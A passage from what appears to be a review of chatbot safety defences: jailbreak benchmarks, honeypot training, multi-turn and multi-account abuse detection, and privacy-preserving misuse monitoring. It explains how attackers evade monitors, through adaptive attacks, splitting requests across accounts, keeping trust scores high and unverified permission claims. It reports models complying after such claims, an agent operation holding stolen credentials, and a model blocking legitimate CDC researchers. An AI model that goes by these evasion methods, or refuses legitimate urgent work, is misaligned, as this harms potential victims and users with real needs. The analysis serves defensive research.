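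The trained guard model also failed against an adaptive program, which could see the model's score and make up to 300 attempts per request. It got 47 of 50 requests past the model. The held-out attack families shared one feature with nearly all the training examples, and the program usually succeeded by changing that feature. For 26 of the 47 requests, it could also succeed without using this class of attack. Real attackers would find this harder because few outsiders can see a guard model's score, but the result shows how much a test on held-out families can miss.

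A defence can hold even when attackers adapt to it. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that every defence relying on the model to protect itself eventually broke, while a filter in ordinary program code let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. The attackers were after a few specific secrets, so the filter could check for exactly those, but no filter of this kind can recognise every insult.

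### The same defence on different chatbots

A defence that works on one chatbot can also fail on another. Niloy and Rahaman compared seven models under attack and tried four simple defences on two of them, with 20 jailbreaks each.

| Defence | Attack success: Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 45% |
| List of banned patterns | 35% | 25% |
| Safety reminder in the system prompt | 10% | 5% |
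| Paraphrasing the user's message first | 60% | 5% |
| Filter for unusual-looking text | 50% | 45% |

Paraphrasing reduced the number of successful attacks on Llama from nine to one. It didn't help on Mistral, where the number rose from ten to twelve, an increase too small to be meaningful. Niloy and Rahaman suggest, but did not test, that paraphrasing may remove wording that a model needs to recognise harm.

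The result for Llama is also uncertain. The judge that scored these tests was the one that missed refusals containing curly apostrophes. In the wider comparison, that mistake accounted for at least 48% of the apparent successes against the same model, so some of the nine may have been refusals. With a more reliable judge, Mistral-7B replaced Llama-3.1-8B as the model that looked most vulnerable of the seven.

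Xu, Hu and colleagues provide stronger evidence, because they tested five defences against all 13 of their attacks. For each defence, the table shows the average reduction in attack success, calculated from their results, and the reduction for the attack where it helped least.

| Defence | Mistral-7B: average | Least | Llama-3-8B: average | Least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety reminder in the system prompt | 31% | 0% | 91% | 62% |
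| Guard model (Llama Guard) | 69% | 21% | 58% | 0% |
| Classifier that reads activations | 88% | 20% | 92% | 46% |
| Fine-tuning (Circuit Breakers) | 71% | 23% | 77% | 24% |
| Second model that rewrites answers | 45% | 2% | 39% | 0% |

The safety reminder worked far better on Llama than on Mistral, probably because it depends on the safety training a model already has. It also did much worse on Mistral here than in Niloy and Rahaman's small test. The fine-tuned defence and the classifier that reads activations were more consistent between models.

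An attacker who can choose will use the attack that a defence handles worst, so the "Least" columns matter more than the averages. By that measure, every defence has a serious weakness on at least one of the two models. The classifier that reads activations has the best averages, but the attacks it handled badly on both models include one carried out over several messages.

### Making failures less useful

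The defences described so far try to prevent successful attacks. In *Training with Honeypots*, Simko, Pandey and colleagues (2026) instead try to make successful attacks produce useless answers. They borrow the word "honeypot" from computer security, where it means a decoy system set up to attract intruders, and use it for an answer that looks like harmful instructions but doesn't work.

Their training makes both real harmful answers and honeypots less likely, and adds a preference for honeypots over the real thing:

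Δ = s(honeypot) − s(harmful) − m

loss = −log σ(β × Δ)

Here s is the average log-probability per token that the chatbot gives an answer, m is a margin, β sets the strength of the preference, and σ is the same function as in SUDOLM's loss. Suppose β is 1, m is 0.5, and the chatbot scores a honeypot at −2.0 and a harmful answer at −1.5. Then Δ is −1 and the loss is 1.31. If training lowers the scores to −3 and −6, Δ is 2.5 and the loss is 0.08. The chatbot is now less likely to give either answer, but if it fails, it is much more likely to give the useless honeypot than the harmful answer.

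Adding this training to two existing defences on two models, each tested against two kinds of attack, lowered average attack success in seven of the eight settings. In the eighth, Llama-3 with Circuit Breakers against an adaptive attacker, average attack success rose from 47.4% to 54.6%. Accuracy on standard tests fell by at most about 1.5 points.

More importantly, honeypot training made the answers from successful attacks on Qwen-3 8B less usable. People rated the answers' usability from 0 to 4, and the average fell from 2.43 to 1.71 with one defence and from 1.95 to 0.84 with the other. An ordinary attack success rate would miss much of this benefit, because a group of automated judges classified 90.6% of the honeypots in the training data as harmful, close to the 93.3% for real harmful answers.

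However, the honeypots are not entirely useless. People rated those in the training data 1.50 out of 4 on average. In one experiment, a strong preference for honeypots raised the attack success rate from 58% to 66%, but lowered the share of successful attacks that produced usable content from 58% to 43%. Overall, the share of all attacks that produced usable content fell from about 34% to about 29%. A weaker preference lowered it further, to about 25%.

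Honeypots can help only when the harm comes from working instructions, which they can replace with useless ones. They can't do the same for an insult, which does harm simply by being said.

### What a fair test needs

A test of general resistance must use whole families of attacks that were left out of training. Rewording old attacks isn't enough, and Kanwat's results show that even new families can share a feature that makes them too easy to resist. The test families should therefore differ from the training families in as many ways as possible.

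Tests also have to attack the defended chatbot directly, because results from stored attacks can be misleading. In *CHASE*, one kind of attack never succeeded when the researchers replayed examples made for other models. When they ran the same kind of attack directly against the trained chatbot, the chatbot refused only 11% to 15% of the time. The two tests used different judges, but that can hardly explain such a large gap.

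Testing with fixed attacks can rank defences in the wrong order. Shah and colleagues tested one model against instructions planted in its input. Fixed attacks succeeded 4.4% of the time after training on outputs and 29.6% after training on activations, but an attacker that learned succeeded 57.4% and 37.0% of the time, respectively. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) examined 12 recent defences, including adversarial training, and found all of them vulnerable to stronger attacks that adapted to them.

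Attackers can also repeat a request. In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) studied four models that refused every direct harmful request when they always chose the most likely next token. The estimated probability of a harmful answer was still 21.1% for Mistral-7B, compared with 0.4% for Qwen2.5-7B. If a single request had those probabilities, ten independent attempts would produce at least one harmful answer about 91% of the time on Mistral and 4% on Qwen. A test that takes one answer per request would rate the two models as equally safe.

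People have to check an automated judge's verdicts on answers from the attacks and defences being tested. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 answers that an automated judge had called harmful, and people agreed with the judge on only 1,437 (22%). The sample drew heavily on attacks that make many attempts, which gives a judge many chances to err. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four other judges did little better than chance on average.

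Shah and colleagues used the same judge with the same threshold, so the near-100% attack success rates they measured against undefended models may be too high. Their near-zero results are less affected, because a judge that labels too many answers harmful makes a defence look worse than it is.

Finally, researchers have to report over-refusal on harmless requests that resemble the attacks. A reader who saw only the results for ordinary requests in *CHASE* would think the defence had no downside. Researchers also need to test enough harmless requests. Niloy and Rahaman checked three of their defences on ten harmless prompts and saw no false alarms, but a defence that wrongly blocked a quarter of all harmless prompts would still pass that check about one time in 18.

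## What happens when abuse is spread over many messages and accounts?

A defence that recognises every known family of attack can still miss abuse if it receives only part of the evidence. Checking a single answer leaves out what the user wrote ten messages earlier, and checking a single conversation leaves out what the same person asked yesterday from another account. The table lists five forms of abuse, from the simplest to the most scattered.

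| Form of abuse | What a check has to read | What falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Open insult | The answer | Nothing that reads the answer |
| Insult that depends on context | The answer and the message before it | Classifiers that read only the answer |
| Slow build-up over many turns | The whole conversation | Classifiers that read only the latest exchange |
| Split request, with a new conversation for each part | Everything the account has sent | The chatbot itself, and any classifier or probe that reads one conversation |
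| Split request, spread over accounts or agents | What several accounts have sent | Records that the operator keeps separately for each account |

### From open insults to split requests

Chatbots sometimes produce open insults in response to a single prompt. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 closed models for Cisco. Across all the models, 27.5% of single prompts seeking hate speech succeeded, as did 26.5% of those seeking profanity, the two highest rates for any type of content. Conley and Chang deliberately included prompts that tend to work, so ordinary users would succeed less often. Missing information can't explain the failures, because each prompt contained the whole request.

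When an insult depends on context, a classifier that reads only the answer lacks the information to recognise it. Cleaner training data doesn't solve this problem. Dinan and colleagues cite an experiment in which a chatbot trained on filtered conversations wrote less offensive text but still responded badly to abuse, sometimes by flirting or hitting back. They also describe a test in which someone taking a strong painkiller asked a voice assistant how many drinks they could have. The assistant replied that it had set an alarm for 10 p.m., and the person concluded that they could drink until then. The reply looks harmless on its own. An exchange classifier, which also reads the question, at least has the information to catch such cases.

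In a slow build-up, each message goes only slightly further than the last. A guard model that reads one exchange at a time may classify every exchange as acceptable. The chatbot still has the whole conversation in its input, so adversarial training could in principle teach it to detect the escalation.

Someone can split a harmful task into parts and start a new conversation for each. Suppose the task has five parts, and thousands of students ask about each part every week. The chatbot receives one part at a time and should answer it. More training can't help, because a chatbot that refused the question would also refuse the students. An anomaly score doesn't help much either, since each question is ordinary.

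Two defences still help somewhat here because they don't depend on recognising the plan. A chatbot limited to parking permits will decline a chemistry question whether or not it belongs to a larger task. If one of the five parts is restricted knowledge, access control can withhold it from anyone without the right certificate. Neither defence helps when a general assistant receives five questions whose answers everyone is allowed to see.

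An attacker can also divide the parts among several accounts or AI agents. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which one agent delegated tasks to others and kept stolen credentials between sessions. If the accounts belong to different companies' chatbots, no single operator has all the messages.

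Hostile language can be spread in the same way. A thousand accounts could each ask a chatbot for one cold but polite message to the same person. No single message would be abusive, but the person who received all of them would have good reason to feel threatened.

### Why linked messages are stronger evidence

Probability theory shows how much an operator loses by judging each message separately. A message's likelihood ratio, R, is how many times more likely an abuser is to send it than an ordinary user. If the messages are independent of one another, their ratios multiply:

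odds of abuse after n messages = odds before × R₁ × R₂ × … × R_n

Suppose the operator acts when the product of the ratios reaches 100, and every message from one user has a ratio of 2. No single message comes close to the threshold, but the product is 64 after six messages and 128 after seven, so the operator acts at the seventh.

Suppose abusers are twice as likely as ordinary users to send each of seven messages. A classifier that scores the messages separately gives each one a 2, so with a threshold of 100 it flags none of them. The operator could lower the threshold to 2, but then as many as half of all ordinary messages might be flagged. If the threshold of 100 is applied to each user's combined score instead, at most 1% of ordinary users can reach it after any given number of messages. This is because abusers reach it at least 100 times as often as ordinary users, and they can't reach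 it more than 100% of the time.

The seven messages count together only if the operator knows they came from the same person. If that person sends three from one account and two from each of two others, the products are 8, 4 and 4, and nothing happens.

Even a product of 128 is weak evidence when abuse is rare. If one user in 10,000 is an abuser, it raises the probability of abuse to only about 1.3%. Abuse becomes more likely than not only after 14 such messages, when the product reaches 16,384. A threshold of 100 may therefore justify reviewing an account, but not closing it.

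The evidence also grows more slowly when an ordinary user's messages resemble each other. A locksmith who asks one question about locks will probably ask more, so the second question is weaker evidence than the first. If the first message has a ratio of 2 and each later one only 1.25, the combined ratio is about 7.6 after seven messages and doesn't pass 100 until the 19th. An operator who multiplied by 2 every time would pass 100 after seven questions and mistake the locksmith for a burglar.

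Harmless messages should lower the product again. If each has a ratio of 0.9, three of them reduce 128 to about 93, so an abuser can partly offset suspicious messages by sending harmless ones. An operator could prevent this by ignoring harmless messages, but would then flag some people merely for using the chatbot a lot.

Linking the wrong accounts causes a different error. If an operator treated everyone on the same network as one person, a chemistry class in which 30 pupils each ask one question would look like a single user with an unusual interest in chemistry.

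### A detector for whole conversations

*CivicShield* (Patil, 2026) applies this idea to government chatbots. The design has seven layers, four of which Patil simulated. The first of these looks for known jailbreak patterns. The second converts each message into an embedding and compares it with 15 sentences about hacking and similar attacks and 15 about government services. It also measures how far the topic has drifted.

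The third layer keeps a running risk score between 0 and 1. After each message, the score changes by

0.4 × drift × similarity + 0.15 × manipulation + 0.2 × escalation + 0.03 × count

Similarity is the message's resemblance to the attack sentences. Manipulation is 1 if the message matches a known manipulation pattern and 0 otherwise, and count is the number of matches so far. Suppose a message has a drift of 0.5, a similarity of 0.4 and an escalation of 0.3, with no manipulation. It adds 0.08 + 0.06 = 0.14 to the score. One such message stays below the blocking limit of 0.5, but four bring the score to 0.56. The principle is the same as in the earlier example, although that one multiplied instead of adding.

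The fourth layer is an anomaly detector that measures six features of the conversation:

- the average similarity to the attack sentences
- the highest similarity
- how much the similarity varies
- how fast the topic drifts
- how sharply the conversation changes direction
- the number of turns

The detector flags a conversation if any of six features is more than two standard deviations above the average for ordinary conversations. Checking six features makes it more likely to catch an attack, but also more likely to flag an ordinary conversation by mistake. If the features were independent and each followed a bell curve, each would exceed the limit in 2.3% of ordinary conversations, and at least one would do so in about 13%. In the simulation, the detector flagged 10.7% of ordinary conversations.

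Patil ran the four layers on 1,436 scenarios, half of them harmful. The system flags a message on one sign of trouble but blocks only with further evidence. The table shows the main results.

| Scenarios | Number | Flagged | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow build-ups written by Patil | 70 | 100% | 100% |
| Harmful requests from HarmBench | 416 | 71.2% | 16.8% |
| Harmful requests from JailbreakBench | 100 | 47.0% | 2.0% |
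| Ordinary long conversations | 150 | 14.0% | 14.0% |
| Harmless prompts from public benchmarks | 550 | 14.0% | 0% |

The system typically flagged the faster build-ups on the fifth of about 12 turns, before the harmful request. This shows that a running score can work in principle. But Patil wrote both the detector and those 70 conversations, and the public benchmarks contain only single requests, so no independent test covers the slow build-ups.

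Patil's own examples were probably too easy. The system flagged 76.7% of single requests written in the style of HarmBench, 5.5 percentage points more than for real HarmBench requests. For JailbreakBench, it flagged 70.0% of the imitations, 23 points more than for the real requests. Patil acknowledges this bias, and the perfect score on attacks that build up slowly may well be inflated too.

Patil reports an overall false positive rate of 2.9%, but every wrongly blocked case was an ordinary long conversation, and the system blocked 14% of those. Some of these conversations deliberately included security-related wording, so real conversations might cause fewer false alarms. But the anomaly detector had learned what was normal from the same 150 conversations, which should have made them easier to recognise as normal. If one conversation in 10,000 were abusive, a 14% rate would mean about 1,400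 wrongly blocked conversations for every abusive one.

The system is also poor at recognising insults. It flagged all ten of JailbreakBench's requests about malware and hacking but only two of the ten about harassment and discrimination, because the attack sentences it uses for comparison are about hacking. Linking messages can't make up for this, because if the detector gives each insult a likelihood ratio of 1, the combined ratio for seven insults is still 1.

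### How a patient attacker keeps a good reputation

CivicShield also gives each user a trust level from 0 to 4. In the simulation, the level rises by 0.5 after a harmless-looking message and falls by 2 after one that the system identifies as manipulation. If the system identifies a share d of someone's messages, their trust changes on average by

0.5 × (1 − d) − 2 × d = 0.5 − 2.5d

per message. This is negative only if d is above 20%. A clumsy attacker whose messages trigger the detector half the time loses 0.75 per message and soon has no trust left. One who triggers it 10% of the time gains 0.25 per message, much as an ordinary citizen would.

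Patil proves a limit on how long an attacker can continue before the system reacts, but the proof assumes that the chance of detection per message is fixed and high enough. Patil notes that attackers who adjust their behaviour may partly escape this limit. Patil considers the hardest case to be someone who tests what the system allows over several sessions and then starts a new one. The risk score covers only one conversation, so it restarts at zero.

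### Chatbots over several turns

Conley and Chang give better evidence of how much difference extra turns make, because they tested commercial models. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts. They also made 6,986 attacks in conversations where the attacker could adapt to the model's replies. The table shows attack success rates for seven of the 15 models.

| Model | Single prompts | Several turns |
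|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

GPT-5.4 looked almost as safe as Claude Opus 4.5 on single prompts but failed more than twice as often over several turns, so a company can't choose a safe model from single-prompt tests alone. Turning on Grok's reasoning mode halved its failure rate in conversations. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the same researchers had earlier found open-weight models two to ten times as vulnerable over several turns.

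Amazon's three Nova models resisted attacks much better over several turns than on single prompts, so spreading an attack out doesn't always help the attacker. The two tests used different sets of prompts, which may explain part of the gap, whichever test a model did better on. Each conversation contained about five attacks, and the table gives the share of attacks that succeeded. The share of conversations with at least one successful attack is probably higher.

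Of the five strategies that Conley and Chang compared, gradual escalation had the lowest average success rate, at 20.0%, and role-play had the highest, at 29.9%. Being able to try again and adapt seems to matter at least as much as escalating gradually.

These tests left out the guard models and other filters that companies add to their products, so they mainly measure trained-in safety. Finished products can fail too. In spring 2026, covert testers from the US Government Accountability Office obtained feasible attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in under 12 hours each, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026).

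*No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cisco researchers got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. The article also gives a success rate of up to 88%, but this appears to be the highest rate in Conley and Chang's study, which was for a Grok model across all kinds of harm, not for any of those three chatbots. The article adds that Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. A safeguard can evidently let a persistent attacker through and still stop people who have an urgent and legitimate reason to ask.

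### Complexity or unverified trust?

Real attackers may not need the elaborate attacks that researchers design. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro you've got this* (August 2026) examined prompt logs that AI tools had left on the computers of people using them for malicious purposes. It found no sophisticated disguises. Most of the time, the user claimed to have permission or to own the equipment, and the model complied without proof.

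One log came from someone running a bulk-mail operation. The model first objected that the recipients had not signed up and that the messages were close to phishing. The user then claimed, without evidence, that the addresses came from an old customer list. The model dropped its objection and invented an explanation for the facts that didn't fit. It failed because it accepted a claim it had no way to check, not because the conversation was long or cleverly divided.

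The analysts also found people who split risky work across sessions and files, so the problem occurs in practice. In another log, a model objected only after it had written the basic tool for an attack. A conversation monitor can also act too late if the evidence takes too long to reach its threshold.

Cisco Talos does not report how often each method appeared. The logs also come from people who carelessly left them where researchers could find them, and more careful attackers may use more careful methods. All the cases involve hacking, spam or similar activity, so they provide little evidence about insults.

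Even so, trusting unverified claims of permission looks like the larger problem at present. Making such a claim takes one sentence, while splitting a task takes planning and enough expertise to put the answers back together. Most attackers will use the easier method as long as it works. Conley and Chang's results are consistent with this, since role-play worked better on average than gradual escalation.

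This could change if operators fix the easier problem by making chatbots accept only verified claims. Attackers would then have a reason to split their requests into parts that need no permission. Verification is therefore a sensible first step, but operators shouldn't expect it to be enough.

Both problems arise because the chatbot lacks a fact it needs. Verification can expose a false claim by establishing who the user is, but detecting a split request requires records of what else the user has asked. A stolen account combines both problems, because the thief inherits the owner's verified status and only a change in the account's behaviour can reveal the theft.

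### Keeping records long enough to link them

Someone has to store messages in order to link them, but many businesses had chosen zero data retention. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains that under this arrangement the provider analyses prompts and responses and then discards them. A guard model can still check each exchange, but it can't link a suspicious message to earlier ones that have been discarded.

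Anthropic ended this arrangement for its most capable models on 9 June 2026 and began keeping business customers' data for 30 days. The change did not affect people on consumer plans, because Anthropic already kept their conversations. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says the change was made because the most sophisticated misuse can extend over many sessions and accounts, and detecting it requires comparing data over time. Some of the misuse Anthropic had observed involved stolen business credentials.

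Banks, law firms and other regulated businesses objected. Some hold legally privileged documents or confidential drug safety reports, and strict rules govern who may read them. Each additional company that stores their data also requires new contracts, customer notices and security audits.

In September 2026, Anthropic announced a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it had developed with more than 100 customers. It separates three things that a provider normally does together:

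- **Storage.** The customer can keep prompts and responses in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys.
- **Analysis.** Automated systems read a rolling window of this data and look for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, or the use of stolen credentials.
- **Review.** Alerts go to the customer's security staff, who decide what to do. No Anthropic employee has to read the conversations.

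The system entered public beta in November. Pogorelec reports that each alert, called a Safety Case, contains no prompts or responses. Staff at Anthropic and the cloud companies can't read the stored conversations, and nobody may use them to train models or classifiers. Customers pay for the storage. On Amazon's and Google's own AI platforms, the cloud company runs the safeguards.

This is a good answer to the privacy objection, because messages can be linked without the chatbot's maker holding them. Some privacy risks remain. A month of conversations that previously weren't stored can now be stolen or demanded in court, and software still reads all of them. Employees may also be less willing to ask sensitive questions if their employer's security team might investigate them.

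Sending alerts to the customer works best when the customer is the victim. A bank, for example, wants to know that someone has stolen an employee's login or that one of its AI agents has broken into a database. If the customer is the abuser, the alert goes to the people it should expose. Anthropic limits the system to eligible organisations, which should keep out most such customers, but this makes the eligibility checks as important as the monitoring. Help Net Security points out that customers now have to staff the alert queue themselves, and a small firm may not have anyone to do it.

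A 30-day record can also miss a patient attacker. In the earlier example, an abuser who sent one message a week would never have more than five in the record, with a product of 32. Keeping records longer would catch more of this abuse but intrude further on privacy. When each company's data is stored separately, detecting someone who uses stolen accounts at ten companies would require comparing ten stores.

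Anthropic's announcement shows that this kind of monitoring is possible without giving up control of the data. It doesn't show how much abuse the system catches, because it gives no recall or false positive rate.

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, a similar approach that OpenAI was testing with early customers in August. It looks for patterns across related interactions while the data stays on the customer's systems, or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys the customer controls. The main difference is that OpenAI itself receives a narrow safety signal, without the prompts or responses. This should make it easier to act when the customer is the abuser, but customers have to trust that the signal is narrow.

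Linked behaviour can also affect what an operator does after a flag. SC Media reports that OpenAI may block an unsafe answer, send the prompt to a less capable model or escalate the case for enforcement. Its reviewers consider how severe the misuse is and whether the user has done it before. A product of 128 can be enough to justify using a weaker model for one conversation but not enough to justify a ban.

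Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. During the pause, the public cannot misuse a new model, even by splitting a request across many messages and accounts, because they have no access to it. But honest users cannot use the model either, and the pause does nothing about models that are already available.
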